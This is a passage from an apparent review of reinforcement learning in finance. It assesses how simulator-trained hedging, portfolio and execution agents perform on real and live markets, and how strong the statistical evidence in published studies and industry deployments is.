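Hedging is also easier to test, because measuring risk takes less data than measuring average return. If results are roughly normal, 15 separate periods of 60 trading days are enough to estimate a standard deviation to within about a fifth of its value, and so to recognize a strategy that halves risk. With the same 3.6 years of data, the estimate of average annual return for a fund with 16% volatility is only accurate to within about 8 percentage points.

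This argument has two limits. A hedge still depends on how volatility and the index move together, and Zernikov's agent did badly in 2022 when that relationship changed. An agent that deliberately leaves part of its position unhedged is also betting on the market's direction, so the drift matters again.

### Hedging S&P 500 options with two instruments

*Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi, 2026) reports the most detailed test of direct transfer. The agent has sold a call on the S&P 500 and hedges it once a day for 60 trading days by trading the index and a second call that expires later. It pays 0.01% on index trades and 1% on option trades. Each day's reward is the profit minus half its square, which penalizes both large gains and large losses.

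The simulator is the Heston model, in which the index's variance changes randomly, gradually returns to a long-run level and tends to rise when the index falls. Colombi and colleagues fitted its five parameters to option prices separately for each of the 251 trading days in 2018. They generated 360,000 training episodes, divided equally among the 251 versions, a form of domain randomization. The simulated index has no drift, so the agent can raise its reward only by cutting risk and costs.

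The agent does not observe the current variance, because it is hidden in real markets. It observes the index, the prices of the two options, the time left until each option expires, and its own holdings. All of these inputs exist in real data, so the policy needed no adjustment before the test.

They first checked the learning algorithm in a version of the simulator without trading costs, where a formula gives the best hedge almost exactly. The agent's positions matched that hedge closely. Being able to run this check is an advantage of simulators, because it separates training failures from transfer failures.

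The test on real prices used 1,193 episodes from January 2019 to July 2022. The benchmarks were the practitioners' versions of delta hedging, which trades only the index, and delta-vega hedging, which trades the same two instruments as the agent. Both apply Black–Scholes formulas to current market prices. The table gives results as percentages of the index's starting level, with the agent's figures averaged over four training runs.

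| Strategy | Standard deviation, simulated prices | Standard deviation, real prices | Average result, real prices | CVaR (worst 5%), real prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta hedge | 1.29% | 1.17% | −0.34% | 4.78% |
| Delta-vega hedge | 0.58% | 0.56% | −0.05% | 1.84% |
| Agent | 0.48% | 0.48% | +0.05% | 0.97% |

The agent's risk was almost the same on real prices as in the simulator, and it still outperformed both benchmarks. Its trading costs were about the same as the delta-vega hedge's (0.059% and 0.060%), so the improvement came from steadier results rather than lower costs.

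The yearly standard deviations are less favorable.

| Test year | Windows | Delta hedge | Delta-vega hedge | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 | 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.31% |
| 2020 | 4 | 2.18% | 1.03% | 0.72% |
| 2021 | 4 | 0.58% | 0.26% | 0.38% |
| 2022 (to July) | 3 | 0.32% | 0.37% | 0.46% |

Most of the agent's advantage comes from 2020, the year of the pandemic crash. Over the other three years combined, the standard deviation was about 0.51% for the delta hedge, 0.37% for the delta-vega hedge and 0.41% for the agent, so the delta-vega hedge, a simple two-instrument formula, was the steadiest. In 2022 the agent had the highest risk, but Colombi and colleagues still rank it first that year on their combined measure of profit and risk because its average result was better. They warn, however, that average results over the whole test are indistinguishable from zero.

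The 1,193 episodes also provide far fewer than 1,193 independent observations, because they fall into 15 separate 60-day windows and all episodes in a window share the same index history. With 15 observations, the standard error of a standard deviation is about 19% of its value even if the results are normally distributed, and the agent's standard deviation is only 14% below that of the delta-vega hedge. The comparison is more precise than this suggests because both strategies faced the same prices, but a single crash still dominates it.

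In the simulator the agent learned to hold more of the second option and less of the index than the delta-vega hedge, and it did the same on real prices. On real prices it held an average of 0.77 units of the option, against 0.70 for the hedge, and 0.12 units of the index, against 0.18. In the simulator the averages were 0.76 against 0.70 for the option and 0.11 against 0.16 for the index.

This habit follows from the Heston model. The Black–Scholes version of the hedge assumes that the implied volatilities of the two options rise and fall by equal amounts. In the Heston model, a shock to volatility fades with time, so it affects the option that expires sooner more than the one that expires later. The seller therefore needs more of the later option to cancel the shock than the Black–Scholes hedge uses. The ideal hedge under the Heston model is 0.96 units, and the agent holds less than that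 partly because options are expensive to trade.

Holding extra options helps in a market where short-term volatility jumps and later falls. In calmer markets it can leave the agent with a surplus of vega, which is a bet on rising volatility. The surplus was largest in 2020, at about 18% of the vega of the option the agent had sold. That was the year the simulator's assumptions helped the agent, even though volatility in the crash far exceeded the 32% starting level of the most volatile training episodes.

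Colombi and colleagues also chose test episodes that resembled the training data. They kept only options whose strike was within 3% of the index at the start, and capped the time to expiry at 600 days for the option sold and 800 for the hedge. The test therefore measures transfer to real price movements but not to unfamiliar contracts. They also dropped contracts whose price quotes had gaps during the window, though a trader could not have foreseen those gaps.

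The assumed trading cost was realistic on average but too low in 2020. Half the quoted spread on the second option averaged 1.05% over the whole test and 1.94% that year. Charging the higher figure would have cost the agent and the delta-vega hedge about 0.06% of the index each, so it would hardly have changed their ranking.

### The same hedging agent trained in different markets

Colombi and colleagues trained on only one kind of simulator, so they could not measure how much the choice of training market matters. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept the agent and the test fixed and changed only the training market.

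Their agent hedges for a dealer who starts with three S&P 500 options, two sold and one bought, and takes on more as clients trade at random times. Each day for 40 trading days, it chooses what fraction of the full delta hedge to hold, where 1 means ordinary delta hedging. Its only inputs are the index level and the total delta of the dealer's options, and it pays 0.03% on index trades. Training aims to improve the average result in the worst 5% of cases (CVaR) instead of the average over all cases.

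The researchers compared these training markets:

- a replay of the S&P 500 and its option prices from 1996 to 2017;
- a hybrid with the same historical index moves, but with options valued by the Black–Scholes formula at a constant volatility of 19%;
- a stochastic-volatility simulator called SABR, in which volatility changes at random and tends to rise when the index falls;
- a simulator with a constant volatility of 19%, the average for the training years;
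- the same simulator at 21%, the volatility of the test period, which nobody could have known in advance.

They tested every agent on recorded prices from January 2018 to August 2023. The table shows how each agent changed the tail loss relative to delta hedging, averaged over three training runs. The last column shows the average exposure each agent left unhedged. A negative number means the dealer gains when the index falls.

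| Training market | Change in tail loss | Range over three runs | Unhedged exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical replay | 3.3% smaller | 2.9% to 3.8% smaller | −6.1 |
| Hybrid | 1.9% smaller | 1.5% to 2.2% smaller | −2.8 |
| Stochastic volatility | 1.1% smaller | 0.3% to 1.7% smaller | −4.3 |
| Constant volatility, 21% | no change | 0.8% smaller to 1.2% larger | +0.1 |
| Constant volatility, 19% | 1.0% larger | 0.1% to 1.5% larger | +0.5 |

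The agents trained in the constant-volatility simulators behaved almost exactly like the delta hedge, which is close to ideal in a market with no crashes or changes in volatility. The hybrid agent recovered more than half of the gain from the full replay, so the historical price moves seem to matter more than the historical option prices.

These differences are small. Over five training runs, replay training cut the average loss in the worst cases from 80.2 points to 77.7, and the best and worst training markets in the table differ by about 3.4 points. The uncertainty is larger than either difference. When Chen and colleagues resampled the test history in blocks of 63 trading days, the 95% interval for the replay agent's improvement ran from 2.1 points worse to 8.1 points better. The test period contains only about 35 separate 40-day windows, so the worst 5% is about two windows. The narrow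 ranges in the table account for randomness in training but not in the test period.

The replay agent also reduced its tail loss by betting that the index would fall. It hedged too little when the dealer's options would gain from a fall, especially after the index had already fallen. Its tail loss was smaller than the delta hedge's in falling markets, by 8.9% in volatile ones and 4.4% in calm ones. In rising markets it was larger, by 9.9% in volatile ones and 7.4% in calm ones. The bet cost an average of 0.65 points per episode.

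A simple rule achieved some of the improvement without reinforcement learning. It kept the hedge close to 95% of delta, with settings chosen on the training years, and it cut the tail loss by 1.3 points and raised the average result by 0.41. The agent did 1.2 points better than a fixed bet against the market equal to its average bet, so its timing seems to have helped. But a dealer who cared about average profit as well as crashes might prefer the simple rule.

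Chen and colleagues' results are good evidence that the training market shapes a policy, but not that training in simulation generally works poorly. Their stochastic-volatility simulator started every episode at the same volatility and used one set of parameters, whereas Colombi and colleagues refitted their simulator for every day of a year. The two studies also scored their agents differently, one on tail risk and the other on profit and variance.

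### Earlier hedging experiments

Researchers have been comparing simulated and real training data for hedging models for several years. Buehler and colleagues' 2019 paper, which introduced deep hedging, included an early transfer test. According to Colombi and colleagues, the network trained on data simulated from a volatility model fitted to past S&P 500 returns, then beat a Black–Scholes hedge on the historical prices that followed.

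*Optimal Hedging with Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, a Tampere University thesis, proposed training a hedging agent on price paths simulated with the Heston model and testing it on S&P 500 options from 2012 and 2013. In *Empirical deep hedging*, Mikkilä and Kanniainen (2023) trained one agent in simulation and another on recorded prices. On real data, the simulator-trained agent beat the Black–Scholes delta hedge, and the agent trained on recorded prices did better still.

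According to slides for a talk on Kanniainen and Mikkilä's *Empirical Deep Hedging* (2023), the agent adjusted its hedge every hour in episodes of five trading days. It trained on S&P 500 options from 2006 to 2011, and the researchers used 2012 for validation and 2013 for the final test. They fitted the Heston simulator to option prices from 2012. They set trading costs at only 0.01%, because higher costs would have let the agent win too easily by trading less than the benchmark.

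In simulations with constant volatility, the agent's results had a standard deviation of 0.046% of the index level, slightly worse than the 0.043% of the Black–Scholes hedge. With Heston volatility, the standard deviation was 0.234% for the agent and 0.263% for the Black–Scholes hedge. The Black–Scholes formula assumes constant volatility, so a learned policy has room to improve on it only when that assumption fails.

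The real training data contained 12,298 five-day paths, but they came from only about 300 separate trading weeks over six years. Each week supplied about 40 paths, from options with different strikes and expiry dates. Paths from the same week share the same index moves. The agent can learn from them how different options respond to a move, which is what a hedger needs, but they add no new market events. A portfolio agent cannot get extra training paths from the same week in this way.

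Mikkilä and Kanniainen agree with Chen and colleagues that training on replayed historical data works better than training in a fitted simulator, but Colombi and colleagues argue for simulation because real data are scarce. Both positions can be right. Replay offers only one history, while a simulator fitted to one year of option prices passes its errors on to the agent, as the agent's positions in the 2019–2022 test show.

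*Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (François, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) made the simulator more realistic by modelling S&P 500 returns together with the implied volatilities of options at all strikes and expiry dates. According to Colombi and colleagues, the paper's agent performed better when it could observe this information. But the simulator reproduced the market's average returns (the drift) as well as its risks, so one has to check whether the agent profits from hedging well or from collecting the extra return that investors earn for bearing risk. Colombi and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the drift.

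*Experimental Analysis of Deep Hedging Using Artificial Market Simulations* (Hirano, 2024) uses an artificial market of 100 simulated traders, instead of a price formula, to generate training prices for a neural network that hedges 20-day options. The traders' orders depend on price trends, an estimate of the asset's value and random noise. Hirano tuned this simulator and two conventional ones, constant volatility and Heston, by repeatedly training a network and scoring it on the S&P 500 from 1931 to 1950. The best versions were then tested on the S&P 500 and Brazil's Bovespa index from 2000 to 2022.

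The score is the price a seller would have to charge for the option to make up for its remaining risk, so lower is better. For a standard call on the S&P 500, with CVaR measured over the worst 5% of cases, the score was 5.80% of the index level after training in the artificial market, 6.06% after training on Heston paths and 6.36% after training with constant volatility. With CVaR measured over only the worst 1%, training in the artificial market gave a much worse score of 11.32%, against 9.28% for Heston paths and 9.22% for constant volatility.

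Across 20 combinations of option, index and risk measure, the artificial market gave the lowest price in seven. Hirano attributes its failures to simulated crashes that were far more common than real ones, which trained the network for the wrong dangers. In another five combinations, a conventional simulator with untuned standard settings did best. Tuning on prices from the 1930s and 1940s therefore helped only sometimes, which fits the evidence that markets change.

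Hirano's simulated traders reproduced fat tails that the Heston model missed, but this did not make the artificial market better overall. The network trained on finished price paths, so the traders did not react to the hedger. The experiment therefore tested the artificial market only as a generator of prices and did not test its main attraction, realistic market impact.

### Portfolio and trading agents

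Portfolio experiments lack the protection that hedging has against errors in the drift. Gelissen and Yuan's vine-copula study proves a bound on the loss from a wrong generator and also tests its agent on recorded prices. Each month the agent divides its money among three US stock indices, three Chinese stock funds and a gold fund. It can short one asset by up to 20% of the portfolio and invest up to 60% in another, and it pays 0.1% of the amount traded.

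The main version trains on a mixture of 100 synthetic price paths and 61 historical ones, then on the historical paths alone. The historical paths overlap heavily because they all come from the same 114 months. Gelissen and Yuan trained ten policies from different random seeds and averaged their portfolios. They tested the averaged portfolio on 22 monthly periods between July 2024 and June 2026.

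The agent earned 34.1% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 2.31, against 24.4% and 1.70 for an equal-weight portfolio. The standard error of the Sharpe ratio is about 0.8. Even if the two portfolios' returns had a correlation of 0.8, the difference of 0.61 would have a standard error of about 0.5, so we cannot conclude from this test that the agent beat equal weights.

The comparison of training methods is more relevant to transfer. Turnover counts both purchases and sales.

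| Training | Annual growth | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown | Monthly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, then historical | 34.1% | 2.31 | 5.8% | 35% |
| Historical only | 33.1% | 2.44 | 4.8% | 60% |
| Synthetic, then historical | 32.3% | 1.94 | 7.5% | 35% |
| Synthetic only | 24.6% | 1.68 | 7.2% | 37% |
| Equal weights, no learning | 24.4% | 1.70 | 5.2% | 0% |

Only the agent trained entirely on synthetic data went straight from simulation to real prices, and it did no better than an equal-weight portfolio after adjusting for risk. In hedging, by contrast, Colombi and colleagues' agent beat standard methods without any real training data, although the portfolio test is too short to prove the difference.

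Mixed training cut turnover by 41.5% compared with historical-only training, with about the same growth. At a trading cost of 0.1%, the lower turnover saves only about 0.3 percentage points a year, though it would matter more in markets that are expensive to trade. Historical-only training had a higher Sharpe ratio and a smaller drawdown. Gelissen and Yuan also compared certainty equivalents, the riskless return an investor would accept in place of the risky one. Mixed training's was 0.9 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from more than 7 points below zero to more than 10 points above.

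Gelissen and Yuan left out two of the 24 holding periods because US and Chinese markets had too few trading days in common. Including them also changes the ranking, giving historical-only training a slightly higher certainty equivalent than mixed training (30.5% against 30.4%).

The reported returns leave out dividends and exchange-rate changes, so an investor who held these assets would have earned a different return. The paper also compares four sets of inputs on the same 22 months, and the version it features has the highest growth in both that comparison and the table above. If those results guided the choice of version, 34.1% overestimates future performance.

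A single policy typically held long and short positions totalling 140% of its capital, but averaging the ten policies reduced this to 106%. Most of the short positions cancelled out because the policies disagreed about which assets to sell short. The averaged agent was therefore close to a long-only portfolio during a period in which such portfolios did very well. If the training data had contained a strong signal about future returns, policies that differed only in their random seeds should have agreed more often.

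*Deep reinforcement learning on a multi-asset environment for trading* (Hirsa, Osterrieder and Hadji Misheva, 2021) found that simulated data helped a trading agent, but for reasons that are hard to trust. The agent could buy or sell short S&P 500 futures and was tested on recorded prices. After training on five years of real prices at a time, it lost 4.4% a year after costs, while the index gained 9.0%. After training on simulated prices, it gained 0.5% when the simulated returns were normally distributed and 7.3% when they had fat tails. The index gained 6.6% in both cases.

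The real-data agent had about 1,200 days of data to fit more than 64,000 network parameters, so overfitting is a likely reason for its failure. The simulators could generate as many price paths as training needed, but their drift was questionable. They switched at random between a rising market with a drift of 25% a year, a flat one with 2% and a falling one with −44%. The switching probabilities made the three equally common in the long run, so the simulated market lost about 6% a year on average, while the real one rose.

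The agent trained in the fat-tailed simulator earned a Sharpe ratio of 0.41, compared with 0.35 for the index. Even with more than a decade of returns, each ratio has a standard error of nearly 0.3. Much of the profit came from 2012 to 2014, and Hirsa and colleagues themselves suspect overfitting.

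## Results from paper trading and live trading

The experiments in the previous section stopped at tests on recorded prices, so they did not cover the step from historical testing to paper trading or the step from paper to live trading. Evidence on both steps is scarce. There appears to be no published trial that ran the same deep reinforcement learning portfolio policy, unchanged, in a paper account and a live account over the same dates.

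The best-documented live use of reinforcement learning in trading is order execution, which is a narrower task than portfolio management. A broker or exchange works out how to carry out a trade that a client has already decided to make.

### Execution systems at JPMorgan, RBC and Nasdaq

JPMorgan tested an execution agent called LOXM on the European stock market and then planned a global rollout, according to Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017). Human Resources Online, citing the Financial Times, reports that an executive at the bank said LOXM's prices in the trial were "significantly better" than its benchmark. The reported remark does not include the size of the improvement, the value of the orders or the length of the trial.

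LOXM learned largely in simulation. Vaslav Glukhov, who led the bank's European research on electronic trading, described the training in Informa Connect's *The latest in LOXM* (2018). The agent chooses how many shares to offer or bid for, at what price, and how long to leave the order waiting. The training program simulates the order, its fills and its market impact, then returns a reward. Market impact is one of the hardest things to simulate accurately, as the tests of order-book generators showed, so LOXM's live results would have been a valuable measure of how well its training transferred. Glukhov said that the prospects of deep learning in electronic trading were not yet clear.

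By late 2018 the bank was running a second generation of the system. *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading* (Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues, 2018) describes training separate policies for short tasks, such as placing an order that trades at once or one that waits, and then training longer-term policies to combine them. This shortens the time between an action and its reward. It also makes the agent easier to explain, which matters because regulators in some regions require trading algorithms to behave predictably.

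JPMorgan launched a deep neural network for executing currency trades in 2019 and later phased it out, partly because the model was difficult to explain. This is one of the few withdrawals on record. According to *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, the reasons were complexity and problems with interpreting data, and the bank turned to simpler models that it could explain to clients more easily.

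Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) calls its execution agent Aiden. The first version, which RBC began offering in October 2020 to clients trading US and Canadian shares, aims for the volume-weighted average price, the average price of all trades in the market over the life of the order (RBC Capital Markets' *Award highlights innovative, collaborative approach to deliver a real-world AI solution*). A second version, Aiden Arrival, followed in 2022. RBC Borealis' *About Aiden*, the bank's own description, contains no performance figures.

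RBC also says that Aiden adjusts to changing conditions in real time, while The DESK's *RBC Capital Markets launches Aiden Arrival algorithm* says that it learns in real time. These claims may differ. A policy with fixed parameters can adjust, for example by trading more slowly when the spread widens, but a policy that learns as it trades also changes its parameters, so its live record covers many slightly different policies. It is unclear from RBC's description which kind of policy Aiden uses.

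Nasdaq's system is the best documented because the exchange needed a regulator's approval. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's approval order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2023), describes how the agent works. The agent controls a type of order that trades halfway between the best bid and the best ask, but only after a short wait. The wait protects investors from trading just before the price moves against them, but if it is too long, they miss trades.

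The wait had been fixed at 10 milliseconds. The agent now sets it separately for each stock:

1. Every 30 seconds, the agent reviews 142 measures of recent trading in the stock.
2. It leaves the wait unchanged, or lengthens or shortens it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds.
3. The wait must stay between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds.
4. If the price becomes unusually unstable, a separate fixed rule raises the wait to 12 milliseconds for three quarters of a second, and renews it if the instability continues.

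Nasdaq trained the agent in a simulation of its order book, built from data on 380 stocks in the first quarter of 2022. In that simulation, Nasdaq reported, the agent increased the share of orders filled by 20.3% compared with the fixed wait and reduced the mark-out, a measure of how far the price moves after a trade, by 11.4%. Nasdaq added the two percentages to report a combined improvement of 31.7%, but this total is not meaningful because they measure different quantities.

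The comparison may also overstate the benefit of learning. The agent's longest normal wait is a quarter of the old fixed wait, and a shorter wait lets more orders trade. When Nasdaq considered cutting the wait from 500 to 10 milliseconds in 2020, it estimated that mark-outs would change by only 0.1 basis points on average. A fixed wait of about 1 millisecond might therefore have achieved much of the improvement without any learning, but the SEC order compares the agent only with the 10-millisecond wait.

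The design limits how much harm a transfer error can do. The agent cannot choose what to trade, and in normal conditions its worst possible mistake is to wait about 2 milliseconds too long or too short. Nasdaq retrains it every week outside market hours and discards the new version if it does worse than the old one. Nasdaq must also get approval before changing the inputs or the permitted range. Markets Media reports that Nasdaq's chief executive, Adena Friedman, later told investors that clients "get huge value out of it", which is a sales claim rather than a measurement.

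| System | What the agent decides | Status | Performance evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOXM (JPMorgan) | Size, price and duration of limit orders | Live trial in Europe by 2017 | Company statement without a figure |
| Currency model (JPMorgan) | Order placement and trading style | Live from 2019, later withdrawn | Reasons for withdrawal only |
| Aiden (RBC) | How to trade a client's order over time | Live from October 2020 | Company statements without figures |
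| Adaptive order type (Nasdaq) | Waiting time before an order can trade | Live after approval in September 2023 | 31.7% improvement, simulated |

None of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison, which would require randomly assigning live orders to the learned policy or the older algorithm and publishing the difference in cost. Nasdaq publishes monthly figures on fills and mark-outs, so outsiders can compare the months before and after the change, but changes in market volatility would also affect that comparison.

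Scholarly reviews do not fill the gap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) covers field deployments in recommendations, auctions, pricing and inventory, but leaves most of finance to other reviews. It lists an order-execution study as a contrast case because the study was not a live deployment.

Banks have also tried learned policies for hedging. In October 2021, JPMorgan began testing a neural network on its own books to hedge Euro Stoxx index options whose terms reset on a schedule. The bank trained the network on simulated data and expected to put it into full use within months, according to *JP Morgan testing deep hedging of exotics*. Like Colombi and colleagues, who used recorded prices, JPMorgan moved from a simulator to real market conditions, but unlike them it has no public measurement of the result.

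### Why execution suits live learning better than portfolio allocation

A broker can find out quickly whether one execution algorithm is better than another. Suppose it receives 1,000 similar orders a day, each spread evenly over one hour, in stocks with a daily volatility of 2%. The average price paid differs from the price at the start by chance, with a standard deviation of

2% × √(1/6.5) × √(1/3) ≈ 0.45%

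The first square root scales volatility from a 6.5-hour trading day to one hour. The second accounts for the average of a randomly moving price varying less than its final value. The noise is therefore about 45 basis points per order, far more than the one basis point that a better algorithm might save.

If the broker assigns half the orders to each algorithm at random, it needs about 16,400 orders per algorithm, or 33 trading days, before a saving of one basis point is two standard errors above zero. Measuring each order against the market's average price over the same hour cancels most of the price movement. If the noise falls to 10 basis points, the test needs only 800 orders per algorithm and takes less than two days.

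A portfolio agent produces one result a day. If its annual return typically differs from its benchmark's by 4 percentage points, a true advantage of one point a year takes 64 years to detect by the same standard.

Execution is also less exposed to several of the errors described earlier. In the fund example, misjudging the drift by 4 percentage points a year removed the whole benefit of investing, but over one hour the same error amounts to a quarter of a basis point. The client decides what to buy and how much, so a bad policy can waste money on the trade but cannot put the portfolio into the wrong assets. A live market also includes other traders' real responses to the agent's orders.

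Live trading still gives an execution agent limited data to learn from. Bacoyannis and colleagues point out that an agent deciding once a second makes 3,600 decisions in an hour, compared with about 200 moves in a game of Go. It may not be clear whether an early trade was good until the order is finished. A thousand orders a day therefore provide a thousand final results rather than millions of independent samples.

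One algorithm's purchases can also raise the price that the other pays for the same stock. Assigning each stock to one algorithm for a day would reduce this problem but leave fewer independent observations. Finally, a broker has a duty to get its clients a good price, so it cannot experiment with deliberately odd orders. Nasdaq compromises by retraining its agent weekly on recent market data and keeping the parameters fixed while the agent trades.

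### A live portfolio that learns from its losses

*OOM-RL*, published in April 2026, gives an unusually detailed public account of a live portfolio. A large language model writes and edits the trading code, and people have the code changed in response to trading losses. The name stands for "out-of-money reinforcement learning", but the system does not use reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because the losses never update a neural network's parameters.

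In the mature procedure the paper describes, a human expert halts trading after abnormal losses and examines what went wrong. The expert then writes a structured report that identifies the fault and the required repair, such as trading less often. The language model edits the code to match, and automated tests check the result before the code can trade again. The early changes did not follow this procedure. The researchers themselves decided on the most important one, a switch from daily to weekly trading, after discussing the losses with a language model.

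The formal reward includes a large penalty for losing 20% of the starting capital. The account never fell more than 16.9% from a peak, so the 20% loss that the method is named after never happened.

The researchers, Kun Liu and Liqun Chen, traded their own money and did not disclose the amount. They ran one account for 402 trading days, from July 2024 to February 2026, with no parallel control. The account bought Chinese shares from the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, without borrowing or short selling. All figures in the table come from live trading and include trading costs.

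| | Phase 1: daily trading | Phase 2: weekly trading | Phase 3: mature system | Whole study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading days | 73 | 235 | 94 | 402 |
| Annualized return | 11.0% | 13.6% | 34.5% | 18.0% |
| CSI 300, annualized | 48.2% | 19.2% | 5.0% | 21.2% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.35 | 0.91 | 2.06 | 0.96 |
| Maximum drawdown | 16.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 16.9% |

The account made money but trailed the index over the whole study. It gained 30.1% in total, while a passive mix of cash, an index fund, bonds and gold gained 39.8%. The paper includes the passive mix only as informal context because its risks differed.

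*OOM-RL* attributes the poor results in the first phase to trading costs that the simulation ignored. The simulated strategy had an annual turnover of 6,700%, and live trades cost 0.08% each on average. If live turnover was the same, costs came to 5.4% a year, or 10.7% if the turnover figure counts only one side of each trade. But the account trailed the index by 37 percentage points a year in that phase, so costs would explain less than a third of the shortfall. Part of the rest came from holding a portfolio that moved only 0.74% for each 1% move in a fast-rising index. Even after adjusting for this, the account trailed by 25 points a year, so the stock selection was probably poor as well.

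The paper does not report the simulator's return, so readers cannot calculate the sim-to-real gap, and the system kept changing in any case.

The later improvement is hard to interpret. With 94 trading days, the Sharpe ratio of 2.06 has a standard error of about 1.6, and the increase from 0.35 in the first phase is smaller than one standard error of the difference. The improvement relative to the index is more convincing, with the information ratio rising from −2.27 to 2.66, about two standard errors. But the researchers appear to have chosen the phase boundaries afterwards, and the third phase begins right after a bad quarter for the account. Choosing the dates this way makes the last phase look better than it would if they had been fixed in advance.

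The paper estimates the third phase's excess return at 30% a year after adjusting for market exposure, but calls the estimate statistically inconclusive (p = 0.094). It also states that the automated testing framework did not cause the good results, since the researchers first committed it on February 24, 2026, in the last week of the study. Real losses probably led people to notice that the strategy traded too much and to make it trade less. A simulator that charged realistic costs could have shown the cost problem without the losses, though probably not the weak stock selection.

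### Contests between trading agents

Contests can provide comparisons that a single account cannot, because several agents trade at once under the same rules. The best-known contests test language models that the organizers prompt to trade, not policies trained by reinforcement learning on market rewards, so a good result is weak evidence about transfer from a trading simulator.

In Alpha Arena, a live contest that the company Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six language models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives in a single $10,000 account. The first season lasted about 17 days, and four of the six models lost money. An annualized Sharpe ratio measured over that much round-the-clock trading has a standard error of about 4.6. The best of six independent accounts without skill would be expected to show a ratio of about 6, so the ranking is almost no evidence of skill.

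LiveTradeBench (2025) tested 21 language models in paper trading for 50 days, using live prices of US stocks and of contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market. Live prices prevent the memory problem described earlier, but each annualized Sharpe ratio from 50 days of stock trading has a standard error of about 2.2.

The FinRL contests, which grew out of the same open-source community as *FinRL-Meta*, are more relevant here. Entrants train reinforcement learning agents for tasks such as stock and cryptocurrency trading. But when organizers score entries on recorded data, the contest is a held-out historical test with many participants, and the winner's score is also subject to the selection effect described earlier.

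Research on language-model traders has similar weaknesses outside contests. Xia and colleagues examined 80 studies, of which 48 reported some control for survivorship bias and 47 explained how simulated orders were filled. Without that explanation, a reader cannot estimate the difference between paper and live trading.

### What trading desks said in late 2026

In one survey reported in late 2026, nearly half of the firms had generative AI in production, but its autonomy remained limited (Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*). Human traders, who have an obvious interest in the answer, told Risk.net in November that agents able to replace them were "a long way off", citing the danger of an agent going rogue and the value of personal relationships (St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*).

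Here too, firms describe automating execution more readily than other parts of trading. Alex Voitenok, deputy chief investment officer at the asset manager Acadian, discussed AI-driven execution under human oversight in *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026).

Other reports describe faster change. Almazora (2026) reported in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* that by July large US banks were giving autonomous agents jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management. In October, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advised readers in *An agentic bank?* to take such claims "with a pinch of salt", because banks have no clear definition of adoption and no good way to measure its return.

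These statements are evidence of how much firms trust their systems, not of how well the systems trade. They also mostly concern generative AI. Such a survey would count a bank that uses a language model to summarize research as an adopter, but might not count one that has run a reinforcement learning agent on client orders for years.

Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026), an opinion piece about AI agents now available to small investors on a popular trading app, argues that most people who actively trade individual stocks lose money or underperform. An agent may therefore beat the average active trader and still do worse than an index fund, which is the more useful benchmark.

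### Why the public record is thin and skewed

Firms have good reasons to keep successful portfolio agents secret. If a policy exploits a pattern in prices, publishing its results invites competitors to look for the same pattern, and their trading would shrink the profit. Banks and exchanges, by contrast, sell execution as a service and want clients to hear about it. This may be why the public record contains several execution agents but few portfolio agents. The absence of published portfolio successes is therefore only weak evidence that none exist.

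Failures are even less likely to be reported. A firm that switches off a losing agent has little reason to publicize it, and a researcher whose paper account lost money may not think the result worth writing up. JPMorgan's currency model became known partly because the bank had promoted it at launch. A model that never got past an internal trial would normally leave no public record.

Short trials make this selection worse. Suppose 20 firms each run an agent with no skill for six months and publish the result only if the annualized Sharpe ratio exceeds 1. The standard error over six months is about 1.4, so roughly five of the 20 agents would pass by luck. Their published ratios would average about 1.8, although every true ratio is zero. If the trials lasted four years, only about one agent in 44 would pass.

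Few firms would wait four years or keep a policy unchanged for that long. JPMorgan replaced its first execution agent within about a year of the European trial, Nasdaq retrains every week, and *OOM-RL* went through three versions of its strategy in 20 months. Each change may have been sensible, but anyone measuring how well one policy transfers to the real market has to start over after it.
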